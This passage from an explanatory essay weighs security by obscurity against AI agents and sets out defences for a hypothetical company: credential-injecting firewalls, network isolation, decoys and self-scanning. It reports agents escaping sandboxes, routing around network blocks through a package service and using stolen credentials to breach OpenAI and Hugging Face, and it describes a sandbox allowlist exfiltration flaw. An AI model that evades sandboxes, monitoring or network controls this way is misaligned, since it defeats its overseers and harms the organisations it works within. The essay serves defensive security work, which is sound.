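If the agent doesn't need to see a credential, Marlow can keep it outside the sandbox. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, an article from a cloud company that sells sandboxes, points out that every program in a sandbox can read a credential stored there in a file or environment variable. Malicious code can copy the credential to another service and use it long after the sandbox has closed.

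Vercel's alternative adds the credential to requests as they leave the sandbox. Suppose Marlow's agent sends a price update to the cloud provider without a token. A firewall outside the sandbox checks the destination and the type of request. If both match Marlow's rules, the firewall adds the token and forwards the request. The provider receives a normal authorised request, and the agent would find no token even if it read every file in the sandbox.

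An agent can still use the powers of a token hidden behind a firewall, so the firewall's rules need to be narrow. PocketOS lost its database because an agent found a token that could do almost anything at the company's cloud provider. Hiding that token behind a firewall would have prevented the deletion if the firewall had allowed updates but refused deletions, but not if it had approved every request.

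The token can also leak back to the agent in a server's response. OpenAI reports that its agents captured credentials through "bearer reflection", which presumably means getting a server to repeat the token it has just received. Marlow should therefore have the firewall add the token only to requests for the provider's real address, and only on paths that don't return it.

### Encrypting the data

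If Marlow encrypts its customer backup, the agent can find it but can't read it without the key. The backup stays unreadable to the agent even if the agent knows which service holds the key, as long as that service releases the key only to the program that restores backups.

People often store the key too close to the data, as happened with the signing key in OpenAI's cache and with BrowseComp's answers. Moving Marlow's key to a different folder in the repository would only hide it somewhere else.

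Even if the key is stored safely, an agent that takes control of the restore program can make the program decrypt the backup. Encryption also doesn't prevent deletion. Marlow needs at least one copy of the backup that the agent's account cannot delete, whether or not the agent can read it.

### Closing the network

Network isolation limits where an agent can send requests, so a stolen secret or a discovered address may be useless to it. Vercel's sandboxes have three network settings. According to Vercel, the default allows unrestricted internet access, another allows traffic only to listed sites, and the strictest blocks all outgoing traffic, including lookups of server names.

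A company that never changes the default leaves its sandbox's network access open. Other mistakes are harder to notice. One program might treat an empty list of allowed sites as blocking every site, while another might treat it as no restriction. Marlow should test the setting by trying to reach a forbidden site from inside the sandbox.

The restrictions can change during a job. In Vercel's example, a developer opens the network to install software, closes it before running untrusted code, and, once a user approves, reopens it to send the results. This is convenient, but someone has to make sure the agent can't change the setting too. On July 19, agents with stolen credentials created public entry points in OpenAI's cloud that could have exposed part of its internal network.

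Agents can also get around a network block through the services it leaves reachable. On July 9, OpenAI's network controls stopped an agent from reaching the internet directly, but the agent then went through the package service, which had internet access. During the Hugging Face break-in, agents used stolen credentials to connect an outside machine to the company's private network, which let them get around the restrictions on its code repositories.

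In October 2026, the security startup AIR showed how an agent in Vercel's sandbox could leak secret information through a server on the sandbox's approved list. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes the flaw. The agent sends the approved server a specially made digital certificate. While handling the certificate, that server contacts a second server, which belongs to the attacker, and passes on the secret information. This doesn't break the sandbox's rules, because the sandbox itself communicates only with the approved server.

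AIR had found no sign that anyone had used the flaw but couldn't rule it out. Its co-founder, Niv Hoffman, told Smalley that Vercel needed time because it was unclear how to fix the problem. AIR sells security for AI systems and has an interest in finding such flaws, but the weakness is easy to understand. An allowlist controls the first connection but not what the approved server does next.

An agent that uses a model on another company's servers has to send that company text, so blocking the connection would stop the agent from working. Li notes that an ordinary request to a model can carry private data.

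### Breaking into a well-defended network

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberate weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the network had stronger security than the small one Claude Mythos Preview had beaten in April. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the network's design as "threat-modelled", meaning its designers had worked through the likely attacks, and says it had gone through a security review.

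GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The conditions favoured the attackers. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. A security team might have noticed the attack within five hours and shut it down. Even so, $50 is very little. Having GPT-6 Sol read every file in Marlow's repository would cost $20, so for the best models, breaking into a well-designed network may not cost much more than finding a poorly hidden password.

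Good barriers greatly reduce the number of models that can get in, at least until weaker models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face break-in in July but couldn't get through Zero Energy, while almost any model could read the token in `deploy_old.sh`.

Results on real products are also more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested whether models could find zero-days in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, up from 14, 15 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the hardest category, Elite.

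OpenAI calls a model's cyber capability "Critical" if the model can, for example, find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected real systems without human help. Before releasing Astra, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. Permission settings at Marlow can't guarantee safety from an attacker who knows about a flaw in the software that checks them.

Most attackers still don't need such flaws. Britain's NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The agency worries that attackers now exploit familiar weaknesses faster. After the Zero Energy result, it advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install security fixes within hours, according to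 *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (KBY Technologies, 2026). Marlow's administration page would be safer still if only machines on the company's private network could reach its login form.

### Several independent controls

OpenAI concluded from the July break-in that no single control is good enough. It recommends several overlapping controls for each security goal, including some that prevent an attack, some that detect it and some that limit the damage. An agent would then have to get past all of them.

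If three controls are independent and an agent has a 10 percent chance of defeating each, it has a 0.1 percent chance of defeating all three. But suppose there is also a 2 percent chance that one weakness, such as a stolen administrator password, disables all three. The total risk is then about 2.1 percent, or about 21 times as high. Adding a fourth control that depends on the same password would barely reduce it.

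The package service was a weak point of this kind for OpenAI. When agents gained control of it, they weakened several protections at once.

OpenAI has since changed the design so that risky code has to run in a virtual machine, which separates it from the host computer more strongly than a container does. The sandbox and the surrounding cluster have separate network restrictions, so an agent that escapes the sandbox should still be limited by the cluster's. OpenAI also wants to stop programs from changing their own network restrictions.

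Detection protects in a different way, by limiting how long an agent can keep trying. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is an estimate made in hindsight, and the alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. Staff had let the test continue after an earlier alert in June.

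Barriers can also weaken over time. A developer might open a port for an urgent repair and forget to close it, or two harmless changes might combine to create a gap. OpenAI therefore recommends that companies regularly have their own agents try to break in. For Marlow, this could include repeating the known-location test every month with an up-to-date list.

### What tight permissions cost

Tight permissions can stop useful work as well as harmful actions. OpenAI had given its test agents access to software packages, and in some cases to the web, because their tasks required it. After the break-in, the company removed the package service from that environment. If a task depends on something the agent can no longer reach, the agent will get stuck, and stuck agents tend to search more widely. Marlow should therefore give agents an easy way to report a missing permission.

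Checking permissions takes very little time. In Hagverdiyev's experiment, typical requests took about 2 milliseconds with either the broad token or the basic narrow one, and 14 to 24 milliseconds when a separate program made the decision. The permissions blocked none of the 2,463 legitimate requests that the models made after reading the planted instructions. But Hagverdiyev wrote the permissions for each task by hand, which would be a lot of work for a company with thousands of tasks.

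Software can write some of the permissions. Hagverdiyev cites PAuth, a system that works out what a task needs from the user's own words. It could authorise 71 of 100 tasks without asking the user anything, and all 100 after the researchers made the wording more precise. Many requests don't contain enough information to set narrow permissions. Li expects this to be a particular problem in scientific work, where people often don't know in advance which files they will need.

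Kanchi is more pessimistic, arguing that least privilege for each task is "not achievable at scale" because assignments change hourly and no organisation rewrites its access rules for every support ticket. But Kanchi's own fixed rule did something very similar without changing the agents' underlying permissions. It checked a record of which agent was responsible for which incident and blocked everything else. This should be practical wherever a company already keeps such records in a form that software can read.

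Enforcement also made the agents more productive in that experiment. Without it, both agents finished their work in 16 of 40 runs with Sonnet 4.5 and 21 of 40 with DeepSeek. With the fixed rule, both finished in every run, because neither could delay the other by interfering with its incident.

The main drawback for Marlow would probably be the demand on its staff's attention. If its agents handle 200 tasks a day and 29 percent of them raise a permission question, as in PAuth's first test, staff would have to answer 58 questions a day. At two minutes each, that would take almost two hours, and people who answer that many questions are likely to start approving requests without reading them. Marlow could avoid most of this by writing standard permissions for its most common jobs, such as correcting a price, and having agents ask a person only when they need something unusual.

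## What is obscurity still good for?

Many engineers accept obscurity as an extra layer on top of a proper login because it makes more work for attackers. Researchers have only recently begun to test how much work it makes for an AI agent.

### Memory chips with secret defences

The closest controlled evidence concerns Rowhammer, a fault in computer memory. A memory chip stores bits as electrical charges in rows. The charges leak, so the chip refreshes every row about 30 times a second. If a program opens one row often enough between refreshes, bits can flip in the neighbouring rows, even if those rows belong to another program. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* explains that attackers can use these flips to reach data they shouldn't see, gain extra privileges or crash a service.

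A typical defence counts how often each row opens and refreshes the neighbours of any row that opens too often. *From Fleet to Lab* (Taneja and Qureshi, 2026) calculates how many counters this takes. Suppose 3,000 openings can flip a bit, and the defence steps in after 1,500 to leave a margin. In one section of memory, a program can open rows up to 620,000 times between refreshes, enough for about 413 rows to reach 1,500 openings each. A defence that never misses one therefore needs roughly that many counters. Checking hundreds of counters at every opening takes a lot of circuitry and power, which is the main reason manufacturers haven't adopted this design. An *underprovisioned* defence uses fewer resources than full protection requires, and the industry relies on secrecy to keep attackers from finding the gaps.

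Saroiu, Wolman and colleagues tested this at Microsoft Research in *AI Agents Can Defeat Security by Obscurity for Rowhammer Defenses* (2026). They gave AI agents seven underprovisioned defences and three possible goals. An agent had to find a sequence of memory accesses that flipped bits, triggered as many protective refreshes as possible, or kept the memory controller (which schedules access to memory) waiting as long as possible. The last two matter because refreshes and waiting slow the whole machine down.

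The agents worked under whitebox, graybox and blackbox conditions. These terms usually mean that the attacker knows the full design, knows part of it, or sees only how the system behaves from outside. The agents achieved the goals no matter how much information the researchers withheld. Saroiu and colleagues concluded that designers should not count secrecy as a layer of defence.

That conclusion is stronger than MITRE's view that obscurity can be a small part of a layered defence. Whether it follows depends partly on how much a delay matters. If an agent needs one hour with the design and ten without it, it succeeds either way, but secrecy delays it by nine hours. For a memory chip, that delay hardly matters, because the same chip stays in use for years.

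The result carries over only partly to hidden files. Someone attacking a chip can try thousands of access patterns and learn about the design from how the chip responds. Opening the wrong file in Marlow's repository usually gives no hint of where the right one is, which favours the defender. But finding a file takes far less skill than working out a secret circuit, and an agent in the repository can list every place the file could be.

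The seven defences were also weak. The experiment therefore shows that secrecy couldn't make up for a defence's weakness, but it leaves open what secrecy adds to a strong one. The cloud token in `deploy_old.sh` is like the weak chips, since nothing else stops someone who gets past the secrecy. The experiment has little bearing on an administration page that has a login as well as an odd address.

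### Should companies close their source code?

In April 2026 Cal.com, a company that makes software for scheduling meetings, stopped publishing the code of its main product after five years. Its co-founder explained in Pumfleet (2026), *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, that finding flaws used to take a skilled person a lot of time, but now anyone can point an AI model at public code and have it search systematically. Pumfleet compared publishing code to "giving attackers the blueprints to the vault" and mentioned a 27-year-old flaw in the BSD operating system that AI had found and exploited within hours.

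Pumfleet also complained that the new AI security products each found different flaws, so the company couldn't tell what was secure. On LinkedIn, he wrote "Open source is dead," according to FOSS Force, an open-source news site. But Cal.com still offers an open version for hobbyists, Cal.diy, and hopes to return to open source one day.

Critics replied that closing code doesn't fix its flaws, and that defenders can use AI too. They pointed to the Linux kernel, which remains open and whose developers use AI to help with fuzzing (testing a program by feeding it large amounts of odd input). daily.dev's *Cal.com Goes Close Source Because "AI Can Easily Exploit Open Source Software"*, which summarises an It's FOSS article, also raises the suspicion that AI was a convenient excuse for a business decision. Cal.diy lacks paid features such as team scheduling, which fits that suspicion but doesn't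 prove it, since a company could sincerely want both more security and fewer free users.

A commenter at FOSS Force raised a different objection, arguing that AI is getting better at decompilation (turning a finished program back into readable code), so all software will soon be open in effect. This is a good argument about programs that customers install. It applies even more clearly to smart contracts, the programs that run on blockchains. *Insecurity Through Obscurity* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) points out that most blockchains can't hide a contract's binary code, so a developer who withholds the source hides less than it seems. But nobody can decompile a program they don't have. As long as Cal.com's code runs only on the company's own servers, outsiders have to learn about it by sending requests, which the company can limit and record.

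Anderson argued that a company's few dozen testers would soon find fewer bugs than its many outside users. AI also weakens this argument, because a company can now run as many testing agents as it can pay for.

By closing its code, Cal.com loses honest outsiders who would have looked for flaws for free. As an invented example, suppose the code has 40 serious flaws and the company's own agents find 32. If the code is open, honest outsiders find and report half of the remaining eight. If it is closed, all eight remain. An attacker with a 20 percent chance of finding any particular flaw in the open code has a 59 percent chance of finding at least one of the four. With eight flaws left, closing the code lowers the attacker's overall chance only if it cuts the chance of finding each flaw to below about 11 percent, roughly half of what it was.

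This is plausible for new code on a well-monitored server. It is less plausible for code that Cal.com's product still shares with Cal.diy or with earlier public versions, because attackers can search those for as long as they like. Pumfleet says the two codebases have diverged significantly, with major rewrites of how the product handles logins and data. Pumfleet also complains that different scanners find different flaws, but that is a reason to want more people scanning.

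The secrecy can also end suddenly. Bugaev's *Security by obscurity is dead* describes how attackers stole about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories in May 2026 through a malicious code editor add-on on an employee's machine. The add-on had been in Microsoft's official store for 18 minutes. After such a theft, a company that had neglected its flaws because nobody could see them would have to fix them all at once.

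Closing the source doesn't have to drive honest researchers away completely. Park and Park use "open" to mean open to scrutiny in general, which includes promising not to sue researchers and paying them for what they report. Cal.com can do both while keeping its code private.

### Buying time

The delay that obscurity provides is useful when the owner needs it only briefly. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each day that someone finds Marlow's administration page. If Marlow takes two days to install the fix for a known flaw in the login software, the chance that someone finds the page in that time is about 4 percent. The cloud token has been in `deploy_old.sh` for four years, and with the same daily chance, discovery over that period is practically certain.

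If agents raise the daily chance to 20 percent, the two-day risk rises to 36 percent. An odd address is still better than the usual one, but that risk is too high for Marlow to take the weekend off.

Obscurity also reduces casual attempts. The blog post *Escaping the crowded echo chamber* defends a web developer who wanted to scramble a site's code to make it harder for data-collecting bots to imitate the site's requests. The aim was reasonable, because a site is better off losing data to ten bots than to 1,000. Another user had dismissed the idea with "Security through obscurity is bad", and many people had agreed.

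Venture in Security (2026), a security industry newsletter, argues without giving figures that attackers' limited attention used to protect far more than people liked to admit, and that agents are now removing this protection.

Reducing casual attempts also makes serious attacks easier to notice, and this benefit holds up better against persistent AI agents. A serious attacker's attempts at `/admin` are easy to miss among the automated ones, but `/heron-42/` gets few automated attempts. Ten failed logins there probably mean that somebody has gone looking for Marlow in particular, and staff have time to investigate.

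### Turning a search into an alarm

A *decoy* is a fake credential, file or system that the owner plants so that any use of it raises an alarm. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so even a single use is suspicious.

Suppose Marlow moves its real token out of the repository and leaves a fake one in `deploy_old.sh`. The fake looks like a normal cloud token, but when someone tries to use it, the provider refuses it and notifies Marlow. An agent that works through all 10,000 files will certainly find it. The more thorough the search, the more likely it is to trigger an alarm, so the same persistence that would uncover a hidden real token helps the defender here.

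A fake credential can also reveal that someone has stolen a copy of the repository. Marlow can't see an outsider reading files on another machine, but the outsider has to send the credential to the cloud provider to find out whether it's valid.

If one real token is mixed with nine fakes that look the same, an attacker who tries them in random order has a 10 percent chance of using the real one first. That is a poor reason to leave a real token exposed, but an attacker who suspects decoys has to doubt every credential it finds.

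Decoys depend on obscurity, because they work only while the attacker doesn't know which items are fake. But if the attacker recognises one, Marlow loses only an alarm, because the decoy wasn't protecting the real token.

### Experiments with decoys

In November 2026, Ghifiardi's *Optional Traps* measured separately how much decoys and ordinary repairs add. The target was a mock service with protected records and a debugging page that leaked its real key. The attacker, a small language model with 4 billion parameters, had to export the records. Ghifiardi ran 20 sessions with the leak, 20 with the debugging page removed, and 20 with a fake key in place of the real one.

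| Debugging page | Sessions in which the agent exported the records | Sessions in which the defence cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gives a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Only removing the leak prevented theft. The decoy let the service detect and identify the attacker, then block all its requests for 15 minutes. With only 20 sessions in each group, a group with no successful thefts could still have a true theft rate as high as 16 percent. The agents also knew from the start which pages to try, so the study didn't test whether they would find the decoy on their own.

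The decoy's location makes a large difference. In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi left the real leak in place and put decoys elsewhere in the service. A larger model, with 9.7 billion parameters, took the real key and exported the records in six requests without touching a decoy. Each setup had only one session, but it is still sensible for Marlow to put its fake token exactly where the real one used to be.

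An alarm is useful only if a quick response follows. In a test on Google's cloud, Ghifiardi gave the attacking program a valid key and had it log in to a decoy system. The service refused the program's next export within 303 milliseconds of the login starting, while another client made 100 requests without trouble. In a trial with several agents at once, the defence cut off three of the five attackers between 39 and 59 seconds after they received a fake key.

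In another of these trials, a legitimate agent lost its access by taking the bait. Its instructions contained the correct key, but it opened the debugging page and used the key it found there instead. Ghifiardi treats this as a false alarm and recommends responses that are easy to reverse, like the 15-minute block.

For a company worried about its own agents, this may be the alarm it wants. If a Marlow agent uses the fake token in `deploy_old.sh`, it has gone outside its scope with a credential nobody gave it, even though nobody has broken in. Marlow should pause the agent and find out what blocked it. Decoys could also show how often agents do this, which a company can't learn by waiting for damage.

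All of Ghifiardi's models were far smaller than the ones that broke into Hugging Face, and stronger models may behave differently. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) observes that attacking agents can recognise some decoys. It also reports that the first decoys for AI agents, in late 2024, contained hidden instructions meant to make an agent reveal or sabotage itself. Developers have since trained models to resist such instructions, and newer decoys are ordinary-looking fake files and services.

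A decoy can still work after an agent recognises it. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites work by Prinos and colleagues in which agents kept acting on traps after stating that they had recognised them. The paper's own system uses an AI model to plan decoys from an application's source code before an attack. Once the system confirms that a client is an attacker, it sends all of that client's later requests to an isolated copy of the application, so even a working attack hits the copy.

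### Decoys that work when attackers know about them

Decoys can also waste a searcher's effort. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, studied agents that look for flaws in source code. Checking a suspected flaw took about 11 times as much effort as suspecting it. On average, agents suspected 32 flaws per run and began to check 24 of them. They abandoned 63 percent of the checks they started.

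The researchers therefore added harmless code that looks dangerous. Each piece seems to contain a real flaw, but the program can reach it only if an input meets an impossible condition. The condition comes from number theory. For example, no square number leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 77. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can prove this quickly. Any number that leaves 6 when divided by 77 also leaves 6 when divided by 7, but squares divided by 7 leave only 0, 1, 2 or 4. The real conditions use a product of two huge primes. The owner, who knows the primes, can verify that the code is safe, but an agent that sees only the product faces a problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

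In 33 open-source projects, the decoys led five models to find 38.7 to 60.4 percent fewer real flaws. The agents spent 30.6 to 51.5 percent of their output checking decoys. An agent warned that there might be decoys changed its strategy but still found 37.2 percent fewer flaws than an agent given the same warning about code without decoys.

This part of the defence no longer relies on obscurity. The two primes work like a key, so publishing the method is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle.

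The agents had a fixed budget, so the experiment shows only that obscurity delays attackers. If discoveries rise in proportion to spending, an attacker would need to spend roughly 1.6 to 2.5 times as much to find the same number of flaws. That might deter someone looking for an easy target, but it is unlikely to deter a government. The decoys also waste the time of honest researchers, who don't have the primes either, so an open-source project that depends on outside help could lose more than it gains.

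### Searching one's own systems first

The same agents that threaten hidden files can find them for their owner. Marlow has a head start because it already has its repository, wiki and server logs, while an outsider has to steal or guess its way to them. According to Venture in Security, the defenders' main advantage is that they can combine information from many internal sources and know how the company is supposed to work. For instance, if Marlow's agent finds a token in an old script, it can check the cloud provider's list of active tokens instead of testing the token by using it.

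Searches of this kind can find a lot. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could look for flaws in their own software. AI Nexus Daily's *Security by obscurity is dead* (2026), a copy of Bugaev's essay, reports that more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software were found in the first month. Such flaws are much harder to find than a password in a file.

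One search for exposed credentials isn't enough. Suppose Marlow has 20 of them, and its agent has a 90 percent chance of finding each one. On average, two remain. If an attacker later has a 50 percent chance of finding each remaining credential, the chance that the attacker finds at least one is still about 64 percent. A second, independent search by Marlow would cut that to about 10 percent. Two runs of the same model tend to miss the same things, so Marlow should use a different model or give the agent different instructions the second time. Results can still vary between runs of one model, though. *Mjolnir* (2026), which describes agents that look for flaws in the software that starts a computer securely, warns that repeated scans of the same code can produce different findings.

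The search creates some risk, because an agent that reads every file also sends every password it finds to the company that runs the model. *Mjolnir* suggests that projects that can't share their code use open-weight models, which an owner can run on its own machines. Marlow's agent should also have read-only access and record where each credential is without copying it, because a report containing the credentials would expose them all to anyone who found it.

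Marlow should then cancel what the agent finds.

### What hiding costs the owner

Hiding something tends to make its owner too confident. Bugaev describes teams that got by with a dependency scanner and a yearly security test because "we're not a bank", and assumed attackers wouldn't care enough to read their code. Without an incident, nothing corrected this belief. Marlow's token has gone four years without an incident, but somebody could have copied it in 2023 and not yet used it.

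Owners also forget what they have hidden, as Marlow did with the customer backup in `misc`. A company can't renew a token or delete a backup that it doesn't know it has. The person who hid it may have left, and a good hiding place also keeps the remaining staff from finding it by chance. If an attacker then uses it, the staff have to work out what it was before they can shut it off.

Repairs also take longer, and Rowhammer is a well-documented example. Memory makers keep the internal layout of their chips secret, so the designer of a memory controller doesn't know which rows are neighbours and therefore which ones need protecting. Saroiu, Wolman and Cojocar (2022) argued in *The Price of Secrecy* that this secrecy makes defences in the controller less efficient and leaves them vulnerable.

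In *Phoenix*, Meyer, Jattke and colleagues (2026) still managed, with great effort, to reverse-engineer the secret defences in DDR5, the current generation of memory. Their attack flipped bits on all 15 chips they tested (The Hacker News, 2025), and nobody can update chips that are already in use. Large cloud companies have begun to reuse memory from retired servers, so Taneja and Qureshi expect some of today's vulnerable modules to stay in service for more than a decade. Publishing the defences earlier wouldn't have made the chips easier to update, but researchers might have found the weakness before manufacturers sold so many of them.

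TU Graz's *Rowhammer bit flips a decade later* (2026), the announcement of a talk by Kaveh Razavi of ETH Zurich, reports that memory is as insecure as it was ten years ago, despite two generations of proprietary defences, and that independent testing is becoming too expensive for universities. Secrecy has evidently made work for the people trying to get the chips fixed rather than for attackers.

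Microsoft took the more open route with Sigries, a Rowhammer defence that it built into a server processor and described in a research paper. Taneja and Qureshi of Georgia Tech studied the paper and found a weakness in how the defence switches between its two modes. They calculated that an attack could defeat it in about a second, compared with an average of 13 years for a simple defence that refreshes rows at random. They also designed a replacement that needs less than half the storage. Microsoft had not published its settings, so they estimated them, and the real time to failure may differ.
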